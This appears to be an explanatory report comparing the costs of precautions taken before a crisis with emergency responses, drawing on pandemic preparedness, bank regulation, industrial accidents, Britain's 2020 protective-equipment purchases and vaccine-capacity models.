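# The cost of precautions taken before a crisis and during one

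## What it means to act before a crisis or during one

Governments and firms can pay for protection before a crisis starts or for an emergency response once it has begun. For example, a hospital that bought face masks in 2019 paid an ordinary price for them, and then paid to store them until they expired, without knowing whether it would need them. A hospital that waited until April 2020 avoided that early spending, and by then its managers knew that they needed masks and roughly how many. But hospitals around the world needed them at the same time, so masks were scarce and expensive, and some nurses treated infected patients without them while orders were on their way. Which hospital made the better decision depends on how likely a pandemic was, given what was known in 2019, and on how much waiting added to spending and infections.

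Bank regulators and the operators of oil rigs and nuclear plants face much the same choice. Prevention is cheaper than cure in some of these cases but not in others, because precautions cost money every year and most years have no crisis.

### Before and during

An anticipatory measure is a rule, investment or stockpile put in place before the crisis it addresses. An emergency response is action chosen and paid for after the crisis has begun. Anticipatory measures consist of prevention, which makes a crisis less likely, and preparedness, which makes it less damaging if it comes.

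| | Pandemics | Banking | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Safety standards for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens | A minimum capital ratio | A valve that seals an oil well when pressure surges |
| Preparedness | A stockpile of masks | A fund, filled by banks in ordinary years, that repays savers when a bank fails | Equipment for capping a leaking well, in store near the coast |
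| Emergency response | Mask orders in April 2020 | Government loans to failing banks in 2008 | The evacuation around the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 |

A bank's capital ratio is the share of its assets, weighted by how risky they are, that its owners have funded with their own money. That money absorbs losses first, so a bank with more of it can survive larger losses.

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) uses similar terms. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017) includes contingency planning, evacuation arrangements and the stockpiling of equipment, the category to which the hospital's masks belong. UNDRR's *Prevention* (2017) has dams, immunization and buildings that stay standing in an earthquake among its examples. Strong walls make a hospital less likely to collapse but don't make an earthquake less likely, so whether they count as prevention or preparedness depends on which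 event one calls the crisis. A fund that repays savers also fits both terms, because it limits the damage when a bank fails and gives savers less reason to start a run.

It can also be hard to say when a crisis began. In *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, the opening chapter of a reference volume on pandemics, Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues place a trigger between preparedness and response, such as an official declaration of emergency. In 2020 the trigger came late. By mid-January there was mounting evidence that the new coronavirus passed from person to person, but many health authorities waited for definitive proof, and the World Health Organization took a full month to declare an international emergency. South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan moved faster. A government that ordered masks on 20 January 2020 acted before the crisis if the crisis began with the declaration, but during it if it began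 with the infections. The bird flu strain H5N1 raises the same difficulty. Sharma and colleagues describe its extensive spread through dairy herds and adaptations that could let it pass between people. A farmer with sick cattle already faces an emergency, but a ministry that fears a human pandemic would still be acting before the crisis.

Governments can commit to some measures before a crisis but do most of the spending only if one comes. For example, Sharma and colleagues recommend that governments arrange emergency finance in advance, with clear triggers that release the money quickly. This counts as an anticipatory measure because the government commits itself before the crisis.

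### What counts as a cost

"Cost" refers to at least four things in this literature. Public spending is what a government pays out. Compliance cost is what firms and individuals spend to obey a rule. Lost output is the value of goods and services that an economy fails to produce, for instance when a recession closes factories or an oil spill closes a fishing ground. The fourth is deaths, which analysts sometimes count separately and sometimes convert into money.

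Comparing the cost of a precaution with the cost of a crisis goes wrong when the two are different kinds of cost. Suppose a government lends money to its banks in a panic and the banks later repay all of it. The crisis cost very little in public spending, but it may have cost a large part of a year's national income in lost output. An analyst who compares the compliance cost of bank regulation with the public spending will find the regulation wasteful, while one who compares it with the lost output will find it well worth its cost.

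The case for a precaution also depends on whose costs and benefits an analyst counts. A poor country may pay the full cost of sequencing viruses, while most of the benefit of catching a new pathogen early goes to people elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues note that such spending may not look worthwhile locally, even though it is orders of magnitude smaller than the worldwide losses averted by stopping a pathogen at its source. They conclude that outsiders should help pay. Adding up everyone's gains and losses does not settle who should bear the costs. As the US Environmental Protection Agency explains in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a policy passes a benefit-cost test when its total benefits exceed its total costs, even if some people end up worse off.

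### Putting deaths, chances and distant years on one scale

Government economists use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with money. EPA gives the example of 100,000 people who could each have their risk of dying over the next year cut by 1 in 100,000, which would prevent one death on average. If each person would pay $100 for that reduction, the group would pay $10 million in total, and this sum is the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay to reduce a small risk, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

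For 2026, the US health department uses a central value of $14.1 million for each death prevented, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). That range is wide enough to reverse a decision. A safety rule that costs $1 billion and prevents 100 deaths has a benefit of $660 million at the low value, which is less than its cost, and $1.41 billion at the central value, which is more. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) raised its value from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 to adjust for prices and real incomes, so the dollar benefits in old and new studies aren't directly comparable.

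The expected cost of a crisis that may or may not happen is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. If a factory has a 1 in 50 chance each year of an accident that would cost $100 million, and no other accident is possible, the expected cost is $2 million a year, although the actual cost in most years is zero.

Sharma and colleagues report modelling by Nita Madhav and others that puts the chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at roughly 20% over ten years, and the average toll at about 2.5 million deaths a year. A 20% chance over ten years is a little over 2% a year. If nearly all the expected deaths come from pandemics of that size or larger, each one would have to kill about 110 million people on average, several times the toll of COVID-19. The average therefore comes mostly from rare pandemics far worse than COVID-19. Modellers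 have the least evidence about these pandemics, and a modest change in their assumed probability would change the average a lot.

Analysts can then compare expected deaths with spending in dollars. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that preventing viruses from crossing from animals to people would cost $20 billion to $30 billion a year. The American value of $14.1 million per death, which would put the toll of 2.5 million expected deaths at about $35 trillion a year, is too high for the world as a whole, because people with lower incomes can pay less for the same reduction in risk. (The method therefore puts a lower value on deaths in poor countries, which many people find hard to accept.) Even at $100,000 per death, a value chosen to be low, the toll is $250 billion a year, and the programme would pay for itself if it removed about a tenth of the risk. Whether it would is uncertain,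 and Sharma and colleagues say that doubts about how well these measures work make it difficult to choose the right level of spending. Analysts can also calculate the break-even probability, which is the yearly chance of a crisis above which acting early costs less than waiting.

Analysts compare future costs and benefits with present ones by reducing them at a yearly rate, called the discount rate. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, gives three reasons for this in *Discounting* (2026). People prefer to have good things sooner. They will probably also be richer later, so an extra pound will do less for them then. The rate also allows for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out. Together these came to 3.5% a year, at which a benefit of £1 million twenty years from now counts for about £503,000 today. Discounting makes precautions look less worthwhile because their costs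 start at once and their benefits may be decades away.

But the argument from growing wealth fits a pandemic stockpile badly, because the stockpile is most useful when the economy has collapsed and people are poorer than they expected to be. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, took account of this by recommending a rate of 3% for ordinary projects and 1.5% for "social insurance", meaning public measures that yield most in the worst times, such as pandemic preparedness. At 3% the £1 million benefit counts for about £554,000, and at 1.5% for about £742,000. The second figure is nearly 50% higher than under the old rate, without any change in beliefs about pandemics. By November 2026 the government had lowered its headline rate to 3% (University of York, 2026).

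Discounting also applies to lives once an analyst has given them a money value. The health department's figure rises with real earnings, and Kearsley projects $15.6 million for a death prevented in 2035. Discounted to 2026, that is about $12 million at 3% a year and about $8.5 million at 7%, the two rates for which Kearsley reports values.

All of these sums depend on a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under a different decision. If a hospital used its stored masks in 2020, their value depends on what the staff would otherwise have done, such as paying the emergency price or going without and falling ill. The Fukushima disaster shows how easy it is to use the wrong counterfactual. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed 20,000 people in Japan and caused meltdowns at the nuclear plant, which forced tens of thousands to leave their homes. A higher sea wall at the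 plant could not have saved people whom the tsunami killed elsewhere on the coast, but it might have made the evacuation unnecessary. An assessment of the wall should therefore count only the losses from the evacuation.

Successful prevention is hard to assess because it leaves no event to study. Researchers can compare places that acted differently, such as South Korea and countries that were slower to respond to COVID-19 in early 2020, but those places also differed in other ways that affected how many people died.

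### Why pandemics, banks and industrial accidents

These three fields are useful because each has a record of the costs of precautions taken both before a crisis and during one. Governments and firms had adopted rules and precautions in advance, and they still faced emergencies expensive enough to be documented in detail. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on regulation after disasters, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) discuss three of these emergencies together: the financial panic of 2008, the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and the Fukushima meltdowns. The panic led to the worst global recession since the 1930s. The blowout killed eleven workers and sent nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Each event brought demands for new rules and criticism of the regulators who should have prevented it. Official inquiries commonly follow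 such crises, and they are a large part of why the evidence exists.

Banks had capital requirements before the 2008 financial crisis, and oil rigs and reactors already had safety rules. These cases can therefore allow a comparison between existing precautions and stricter or different ones, but seldom between precautions and none at all.

Crises recur much more often in some fields than in others, which affects how much people can learn from experience. Minor industrial accidents are common enough for engineers to count them and study their causes, though disasters on the scale of Fukushima are rare. A single country may go decades without a banking crisis, but many countries have had one, and economists can pool their histories. The record is thinnest for pandemics. Most of the modern respiratory ones are the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 and then COVID-19, and each reached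 much of the world at once, so the countries affected do not count as separate cases. Even the basic frequency is therefore open to dispute. Sharma and colleagues report modelling that puts the chance of a catastrophe like COVID-19 at about 20% in any decade, twice the chance implied by the common claim during COVID-19 that such a catastrophe comes once a century.

Artificial intelligence has no such record of catastrophes, because the most damaging outcomes that people fear have not happened. For example, Sharma and colleagues mention that AI, together with synthetic biology and automated laboratories, could enable a small group, or even one person, to create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of that by counting past cases, or work out the cost of the emergency response from old accounts. Governments and developers still have to decide how much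 to spend now on making frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) safe, and whether to write binding rules now or later. They must base these decisions partly on evidence from fields where people have already paid for both precautions and emergencies, and partly on an argument about how far AI resembles those fields.

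## How the cost of acting early is compared with the cost of waiting

To compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of a crisis that may never come, analysts can convert both to yearly amounts. This simple calculation helps explain why some experts expect pandemic preparedness to return thousands of dollars for each dollar spent, while others doubt that it pays for itself.

### The break-even probability

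Suppose a government can take a precaution that costs K up front and m a year to maintain. The discount rate is r, and the probability of a crisis in any given year is p. The crisis costs a total of W if the government has waited and E if it has prepared. E is rarely zero, because a prepared country still suffers some harm and pays for an emergency response.

Spending K now is equivalent to paying rK every year forever, so the measure costs rK + m a year. In return it saves W − E whenever a crisis comes, which makes the expected saving p(W − E) a year. Acting early is cheaper when the expected saving exceeds the yearly cost, that is, when

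p > (rK + m) / (W − E)

The break-even probability is the yearly cost of a measure divided by the amount it would save in a crisis. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion up front and $1 billion a year, and would save $200 billion in a crisis. At a discount rate of 4%, the upfront cost adds $0.4 billion a year, for a total of $1.4 billion. Dividing that by $200 billion gives a break-even probability of 0.7% a year, or about one crisis in 143 years. A government that estimates the yearly chance of a crisis at 1% should buy the measure, and one that estimates it at 0.5% should wait.

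To find how likely a crisis must be for an early measure to break even, analysts should divide the cost of the measure by the loss it would prevent. If a crisis would cost $1 trillion and the measure would save $200 billion of that, an analyst who divides by the full $1 trillion gets a break-even probability of 0.14% instead of the correct 0.7%.

The formula holds only if the probability stays constant, crises can recur, and neither costs nor losses grow. If only one crisis can ever happen and maintenance stops after it, the break-even probability rises only from 0.70% to 0.74%. If losses grow by 2% a year and the maintenance cost doesn't, it falls from 0.70% to 0.35%. When the probability is rising and the government can buy the measure at any time, buying is cheapest when the probability passes the break-even level. If the measure takes five years to build, the government has to start five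 years before that.

The formula also treats a loss of $200 billion as exactly 200 times as bad as a loss of $1 billion, although a loss large enough to impoverish a country does more harm per dollar than a small one. And it leaves out option value, which is what a government gains by keeping its choice open until it knows more.

The discount rate matters more when more of the money is spent up front. In the example, where most of the cost is maintenance, the break-even probability is about 0.6% at a discount rate of 1.5% and 0.85% at 7%. A measure that costs $35 billion up front and nothing afterwards has the same break-even probability as the example at a rate of 4%, but its break-even probability rises from 0.26% at 1.5% to 1.2% at 7%.

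### Why studies of past disasters overstate the return

The benefit-cost ratio is the value of a measure's benefits divided by its cost. If the yearly chance of a crisis is 1%, the measure in the example saves an average of $2 billion a year and costs $1.4 billion, a ratio of about 1.4. If a researcher instead studies a crisis that struck in the measure's first year, the measure would have cost $11 billion by then and saved $200 billion, a ratio of about 18. The second ratio is higher because it is calculated as if the crisis were certain and immediate.

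The error is clearer with a hundred unrelated hazards, each with a 1% yearly chance of striking and its own protective measure on the same terms. In an average year one of them strikes, and an inquiry finds that spending $11 billion would have saved $200 billion. But nobody knew beforehand which hazard would strike, and protecting against all hundred costs $140 billion a year. If each hazard's yearly chance were 0.5%, the measures would save $100 billion a year on average, less than they cost, yet every inquiry would still find that the savings were 18 times the spending.

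Case studies start from disasters that happened, which creates selection bias: the cases studied differ systematically from the cases researchers want to learn about. They leave out precautions that were never needed, as well as false alarms, in which people paid for protection against a harm that never came or was much smaller than they feared. If a crisis has a 1% chance of happening each year, 74% of precautions against crises of this kind would go thirty years without one.

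### What the pandemic panels asked for

COVID-19 led to several requests for preparedness funding that was expected to bring very large returns. The first, *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), came from the High Level Independent Panel set up by the G20, a forum of large economies. It called for at least $15 billion a year in new international funding, as well as more domestic spending. The World Health Organization and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs* (2022) estimated the need at about $31 billion a year, which the World Bank's *Establishment of a Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention Preparedness and Response* describes as additional to existing spending. The G20 reconvened its panel in 2025, and the panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) set much larger benchmarks, though these include money that governments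 already spend.

| | Yearly spending | Return claimed |
|---|---|---|
| G20 High Level Independent Panel, 2021 | $15 billion in international money, about $34 billion with domestic spending | A pandemic costs government budgets 700 times the first sum and 300 times the second |
| World Health Organization and World Bank, 2022 | $31.1 billion, including $10.5 billion in new aid | For the United States, $1,703 in health gains and $1,102 in economic gains per dollar |
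| G20 High Level Independent Panel, 2025 | 0.1–0.2% of GDP, or $110–220 billion, plus 0.5–1% of richer countries' defence budgets | A "very high rate of return", given average losses of over $700 billion a year |

The most detailed criticism of these figures comes from REPPARE, a small research group at the University of Leeds. Its project page, *Re-Evaluating the Pandemic Preparedness And REsponse agenda (REPPARE)*, lists the Brownstone Institute as its funder. Brownstone is an American think tank known for opposing COVID-19 lockdowns, and REPPARE's reports are hostile to lockdowns too. This funding and these views are reasons to read the reports warily, but much of their case is arithmetic that anyone can check.

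### Where the multiples come from

The 2021 panel did not explain its multiples of 300 and 700, so Brown, Bell and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct them in *The Cost of Pandemic Preparedness*. The International Monetary Fund had put the fiscal cost of COVID-19 at over $10 trillion by March 2021. Dividing that sum by $15 billion gives about 700, and by $34 billion about 300.

If this is right, the panel divided the cost of a whole pandemic by one year's spending. Its sentence is true as written, but 300 is the number of years of spending that would cost as much as one pandemic, not a benefit-cost ratio. If pandemics came once in 300 years, the spending would only break even, even if it removed their entire cost.

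The panel also estimated, more carefully, that if the next major pandemic came 10 or 20 years later, it would cost governments 10 to 25 times what they had spent on preparedness by then, in present values. Assuming a $10 trillion pandemic, spending of $34 billion a year and a discount rate of 4% reproduces that range almost exactly. In a footnote, the panel supposed that preparedness would halve both the chance of a pandemic and its cost, which would cut the expected loss by 75% and lower the range to 8 to 18.

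These ratios still depend on how likely a pandemic is. Brown and colleagues prefer a historical estimate by Marco Marani and others that an event like COVID-19 happens once in 129 years on average. At that rate, the expected fiscal cost is about $78 billion a year, and spending $34 billion to avoid 75% of it gives a ratio of 1.7. The modelling that Sharma and colleagues report, with a 20% chance in any decade, gives a ratio of about 5. Both figures leave out deaths and private losses, so the full return would be higher, as the panel pointed out. But a plausible change in the yearly chance triples the ratio. If preparedness removed only a quarter of the cost, the lower ratio would fall to about 0.6.

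Experts disagree about whether the chance of a pandemic is rising. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that helped staff the 2021 panel, argued that outbreaks were becoming more frequent and saw a significant risk of a pandemic at least as damaging as COVID-19 within fifteen years. REPPARE answers that laboratories have become much better at detecting outbreaks. Genetic tests that can tell a new virus from an ordinary fever did not exist in the 1960s, so some of the recorded increase must come from better testing, though how much is unclear.

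The 2022 ratios came from a model built at Imperial College London. According to Brown and colleagues, pandemics in the model occur every ten years and are divided equally among four types, so an event like the 1918 influenza occurs every 40 years. Marani's group put the interval for such an event at 292 or 877 years. Correcting for this would cut the return by a factor of 22 at most, which still leaves more than $125 per dollar, so other assumptions must also matter. One is that the comparison case is a pandemic that governments do nothing to slow. Another is that a vaccine arrives after a year and ends transmission, whereas COVID-19 vaccines did not end transmission.

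Doohan, one of the Imperial modellers, later published a much wider range in *Projecting societal costs of potential pandemics* (2023). After taking the chance of a pandemic into account, Doohan found returns from below zero, for a mild pandemic in a poor country, to more than 1,000%, for a severe one in a rich country. A return of 1,000% means about $11 back for each dollar. Doohan still concluded that the results strengthen the case for investment. *From Crisis to Confidence*, an article on the Asian Development Bank's Development Asia website, still repeats the older ratios of $1,703 and $1,102 without mentioning that they are American figures or how often pandemics occur in the model.

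### The $700 billion estimate

In 2025 the panel used an average yearly loss, which is a better basis for the comparison because it already includes the chance of a pandemic. It also implies far smaller returns than the earlier multiples. If pandemics cost $700 billion a year on average, the $34 billion package of 2021 could return at most about $21 for every dollar spent, and only if it prevented every pandemic.

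The estimate comes from the economists Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Tan, who made it to assess spending on spare vaccine capacity. Glennerster was also a member of the 2025 panel. *Closing the Deal?* (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analyses the estimate. The three economists put the present value of all future losses at $17.8 trillion, or $712 billion a year, which implies a discount rate of 4%. The same yearly losses would have a present value of $47 trillion at 1.5% and $10 trillion at 7%.

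Deaths make up the largest part of the estimated cost, valued at $1.3 million each regardless of age, although COVID-19 mostly killed old people. The death rates come from epidemics between 1600 and 1945, before most modern medicine. For lost output, the economists fitted a line through five past outbreaks. They put the loss at 14.4% for COVID-19 and 6% for the far deadlier 1918 influenza.

Von Agris and colleagues attribute that difference to lockdowns and argue that the cost of a policy should not be counted as a cost of the virus. Their argument is only partly convincing, because W is what a crisis would cost an unprepared government, including the cost of how that government would actually respond. If it would close schools and businesses again, those losses belong in W even if the closures are unwise. They also concede that countries with few restrictions still suffered from broken supply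 chains and the global downturn. Their objection is stronger when it concerns alternatives, because a government that could avoid most of the loss by planning a milder response should compare expensive preparedness with that cheaper plan.

The group's doubts about whether preparedness works are harder to dismiss, because the panel's own reports support them. In 2021 the panel acknowledged that existing scores of national preparedness had poorly predicted how countries fared against COVID-19. In 2025 it noted that the world had spent just over $100 billion a year on preparedness from 2016 to 2020 and was still largely unprepared. One difficulty is that preparedness has no agreed definition. *Financing for pandemic preparedness*, a systematic review by Duran Fernandez et al. (2024), found that this prevents an accurate estimate of the funding shortfall. Von Agris and colleagues' argument about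 COVID-19 vaccines is weaker. They point out that the first trials showed no reduction in deaths from all causes, but those trials recorded too few deaths to detect one.

REPPARE also objects that the money has other uses. The $10.5 billion in new aid would equal more than a quarter of all health aid in 2022, while malaria kills over 600,000 people a year and tuberculosis over 1.2 million. A benefit-cost ratio above one is therefore not enough to justify the spending. If malaria control returned $3 per dollar, the break-even probability in the earlier example would triple to 2.1%. The panel insisted in 2021 that the new money must add to existing aid, but Brown and colleagues note that aid for basic health care had already fallen by about a third between 2019 and 2020, as donors paid for the response to COVID-19.

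The panel has made no known public reply to either REPPARE report. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, grew out of the panel's first report. In its *Global Health Security and the Elusive Economic Lens*, advisers to the fund concede the related point that finance ministries still lack a widely trusted way to judge the return on preparedness, partly because it is hard to value a disaster that did not happen.

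### How rare catastrophes dominate the average

Suppose the measure in the first example would also save $10 trillion in a much worse crisis. If that crisis has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, it adds $1 billion to the expected saving and raises the benefit-cost ratio from 1.4 to 2.1. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, it adds $5 billion and raises the ratio to 5. A century of records is not enough to distinguish the two cases, because it would contain no such crisis 99% of the time in the first case and 95% of the time in the second.

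Estimates of average yearly deaths from pandemics also depend heavily on how often the worst ones occur. The 1918 influenza killed roughly 50 million people, equivalent to about 220 million in today's population. A pandemic that deadly would average about 250,000 deaths a year if it came once in 877 years, and about 750,000 if it came once in 292 years. Events like COVID-19, with 7.5 million reported deaths once in 129 years, add only about 58,000 a year.

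The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of model or period. The table uses a value of $1.3 million per death and shows the share of deaths that spending $34 billion a year would have to prevent to pay for itself.

| Estimate | Deaths a year | Value | Share to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Agris and colleagues, the half-century before COVID-19 | 19,000 | $25 billion | More than all |
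| The same count extended to 2024, with reported COVID-19 deaths | About 150,000 | $200 billion | 17% |
| Forecast cited by the G20 High Level Independent Panel in 2021 | 400,000 | $520 billion | 7% |
| Forecast cited by the G20 High Level Independent Panel in 2025 | 2.5 million | $3.25 trillion | 1% |

The panel cited two forecasts, four years apart, that differ by a factor of six. Changing the discount rate has a much smaller effect. For a pandemic twenty years away, the 2021 panel's ratio of about 10 rises to 13 at a discount rate of 1.5% and falls to 7 at a rate of 7%.

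Von Agris and colleagues consider the highest forecast unrealistic because most of it comes from disasters before antibiotics, including medieval plague. They have a point, since many of the deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic were from bacterial infections that doctors can now treat. But their own average stops just before COVID-19, the deadliest pandemic in a century, and this selection bias lowers it. COVID-19 killed millions of people even though antibiotics were available. A record of natural outbreaks also contains no information about engineered pathogens.

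It is also uncertain whether preparedness would help much in the worst cases. In Doohan's model, the benefits of preparedness rise as a disease becomes more severe and more transmissible, but Brown and colleagues expect early suppression to fail most often against pathogens that spread fast. A pandemic that overwhelmed every precaution would raise W and E by the same amount, so fear of one would be no reason to buy the measure.

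## Buying supplies and vaccines before and during a pandemic

To use the break-even formula, we have to know how much a precaution would save in a crisis, and for most precautions nobody has measured this. Pandemic supplies are a partial exception, because governments bought the same goods in an ordinary year and in an emergency, and auditors compared the prices. Economists have also modelled the cost of spare vaccine factories and how much harm they would avert.

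### Why emergency purchases cost more

Between February and July 2020, the British health department ordered 32 billion items of protective equipment for £12.5 billion. The same items would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices, according to *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. The price of nearly every item rose, by between 166% for respirator masks and 1,310% for body bags. The rise for body bags added the least to the bill because the department bought few of them, and the rise for gowns added the most. The last column of the table shows each price rise multiplied by the number of items ordered.

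| Item | Price in 2019 | Price in 2020 | Items ordered | Extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowns and coveralls | £0.33 | £4.50 | 760 million | £3.2 billion |
| Face masks | £0.11 | £0.40 | 7.9 billion | £2.3 billion |
| Gloves | £0.02 | £0.12 | 13.9 billion | £1.4 billion |
| Respirator masks | £0.94 | £2.51 | 591 million | £0.9 billion |
| Body bags | £1.00 | £14.10 | About 1 million | Under £0.02 billion |

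Demand jumped in many countries at once while supply fell. China, the largest manufacturer, exported less in February 2020, and some other governments restricted exports to keep equipment for their own hospitals. Buyers then bid against one another for what was left. Paying more did not bring the goods in time, because manufacturers still had to make many of them and ship them to Britain. The number of COVID-19 patients in hospital peaked in the first half of April, but suppliers new to the department delivered only 55 million items that month, compared with 2.4 billion in July.

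Contracts signed in advance failed too. The government's pandemic plan included eight "just in time" contracts for 6.8 million respirator masks and 2.5 million pairs of safety glasses. No supplier delivered the agreed amount, partly because of the export restrictions, though one sent 149,000 masks late. Such contracts cost less than keeping a full warehouse in ordinary years, but they depend on the same factories and open borders as emergency orders.

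Haste also led to mistakes. The department ordered 75 million respirator masks with ear loops, worth £214 million, although its own specifications called for head straps. One of the two suppliers later agreed to send a different kind of mask for most of its order.

### What a stockpile would have saved

The £10 billion gap is larger than the cost of not having a stockpile, partly because some of it does not come from higher prices. The auditors' prices and quantities show that the £12.5 billion includes about £1.6 billion for face visors, which the department's buyers had not bought in 2019, while the £2.5 billion appears to leave them out. Without visors, the gap is about £8.4 billion.

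The department also ordered far more than it needed. The 32 billion items it ordered would have lasted about five years at the rate it sent equipment to the front line between March and July. In a follow-up investigation, the National Audit Office reported 3.9 billion surplus items, 3.6 billion the department considered unsuitable for front-line use and 1.5 billion past their expiry date. Storage had cost £737 million by October 2021, more than half of it in penalties for keeping goods in containers too long, and contract disputes put another £2.7 billion at risk. Nobody would have planned in 2019 to stockpile all of this, so the extra price the department paid for it is a poor measure of how much a sensible stockpile would have saved.

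An alternative is a stock of about 3 billion items, enough for six months at the actual rate of use. It would have cost about £245 million at 2019 prices, with the same mix of goods as the 2020 order. The department later paid £7 million a month to store its 3.9 billion surplus items. At that rate, storing 3 billion would cost about £65 million a year. If a fifth of the stock expired each year, replacing it would add £49 million. At a discount rate of 4%, the upfront cost adds another £10 million, for a total of about £124 million a year. In 2020 this stock would have saved roughly £830 million by avoiding higher prices. Counting only that saving, the stock would break even if the probability of a pandemic were about 15% a year, or one every seven years.

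Pandemics like COVID-19 are much rarer than that. If one comes every hundred years, the stock has to save about £12.4 billion each time, and £11.6 billion of that has to come from something other than lower prices on the stored items. Some could come from having time to wait. With six months' supply in a warehouse, the department could have ordered the rest later and more carefully, and might have avoided much of the £8.4 billion.

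The stock might also have prevented illness. On 21 April 2020 the national store held 13,700 gowns against an estimated need of 454,500 a day. In surveys that spring, at least 30% of participating care workers, doctors and nurses said they had too little protective equipment. Employers linked 126 deaths among health and care workers to infection at work, but the auditors could not establish whether equipment played any role. The case for a stockpile rests mostly on these wider benefits, which nobody has measured.

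Hospitals can make a stockpile cheaper by using the oldest items and replacing them, but this works only for goods they use in ordinary years. The health service's central buyer ordered 1.2 billion gloves but only 1.4 million gowns in six months of 2019. At that pace, hospitals would take almost thirty years to use up a six-month pandemic supply of gowns.

In January 2020, Britain had a stockpile that planners had sized for influenza. Together with a smaller reserve for leaving the European Union without a deal, it held enough respirator masks for 67 days of the estimated need, enough aprons for seven days and almost no gowns. In June 2019, government advisers had recommended adding gowns, but officials were still studying the market because they normally bought slowly to get a lower price. About 6 million masks had expired and needed testing and new labels. The stock was in a warehouse built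 for long-term storage, and the distribution contract set a four-week timetable. A realistic budget for a stockpile therefore has to cover inspection and delivery as well as the goods.

### Building vaccine factories in advance

Governments can pay in advance for factories that could make a vaccine against a new virus, though they cannot stockpile the vaccine itself before the virus appears. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, compare such a programme with waiting until a pandemic starts. They cite an estimate by Castillo and others that, during COVID-19, having the capacity to make 1.5 billion courses of vaccine a year three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion to the world. Castillo's group valued the capacity to make one course a year at about $5,800 in early 2021, when vaccines sold for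 $6 to $40. Companies that receive such a small part of the benefit have little reason to build spare factories at their own expense.

The model begins with how often pandemics arrive. It uses the historical record compiled by Marani's group, which lists 476 epidemics since 1600, with data on duration and deaths for 271 of them. An epidemic's intensity, i, is the number of deaths per thousand people per year. The long record shows how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones, and the last twenty years of data, seven of which had a detectable epidemic, set the overall frequency. The yearly chance of an epidemic of at least intensity i is

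P(i) = 0.35 × 0.38 × [1 + 1.41 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−1/1.41)

Here 0.35 is seven years out of twenty, and 0.38 is the modelled chance that an epidemic exceeds the smallest detectable size. The three economists give COVID-19 an intensity of 0.32, which corresponds to about 7.5 million deaths over three years. On their curve, a pandemic at least that severe would come once in 105 years. They also list an estimate of 21.3 million excess deaths, and a pandemic that deadly would come about once in 215 years. To avoid extrapolating too far, they cap intensity at 17.8, the level implied by the highest credible death toll for the 1918 influenza.

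The economists next convert intensity into losses, valuing each death at $1.3 million as before. They fitted a line through past outbreaks to estimate the loss of output as 2.09 × i^0.46 percent of world GDP, where i is intensity. The loss from missed schooling is 72% as large. A pandemic ten times as deadly therefore causes ten times the loss from deaths but only about three times the loss of output. The expected loss from the next significant pandemic, meaning one at least half as intense as COVID-19, has a present value of $8.4 trillion.

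The programme would add enough capacity to make 24 billion courses a year, about three for every person alive. It needs this much because most vaccine candidates fail. The model assumes that 30% of the capacity will be set up for a vaccine that works, 40% can be switched to a working vaccine after a delay, and 30% will be useless. The delay is two months for mRNA vaccines and six months for other types. A third of the capacity is for mRNA vaccines and costs $1.50 per yearly course. The rest costs $3 per yearly course, bringing the total to $60 billion. About 8% of the capacity wears out each year, so maintenance costs $5 billion a year.

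In the alternative scenario, governments wait for a pandemic but then act sensibly, paying for factories while vaccine trials are still running. They can still obtain capacity for at most 4.5 billion courses a year, and each addition costs more than the last. They spend $53 billion during the pandemic, compared with $22 billion for governments that prepared. With preparation, the world can vaccinate 70% of its population in six months, about seven months sooner than without it.

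Those months are valuable because the first vaccinations prevent the most harm. Protecting the most vulnerable 13% of people removes about 40% of the harm, protecting half of the population removes about 82%, and protecting 70% ends the pandemic. The economists then halve the benefits, since treatments might reduce the harm anyway and some people will refuse vaccination. The programme has benefits with a present value of $785 billion and costs of $50 billion, while waiting has benefits of $246 billion and costs of $15 billion. The net gain from acting early is therefore $504 billion.

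### How much the result depends on its assumptions

At a discount rate of 4%, a programme costing $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year is equivalent to one costing $7.4 billion a year. If we count only pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 and assume one every 105 years, the programme would have to save about $780 billion in each to break even. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, cites the higher estimate by Madhav's group of at least one every 50 years, which lowers the required saving to $370 billion per pandemic.

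Whether the programme would save that much depends on how one measures the losses from COVID-19. In the model, the programme averts about 6% of the loss from the next significant pandemic. COVID-19 cost about $24 trillion in lost output and schooling, and averting about 6% of that would save $1.5 trillion, nearly twice the $780 billion needed. But by the model's own loss formulas, a year at COVID-19's intensity costs only about $5 trillion, including deaths, and the saving would be roughly $340 billion. Much of the estimated gain therefore comes from pandemics worse than COVID-19.

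Glennerster and colleagues tested the result by changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Gain over waiting |
|---|---|
| None | $504 billion |
| Pandemics half as likely | $293 billion |
| Pandemics twice as likely | $749 billion |
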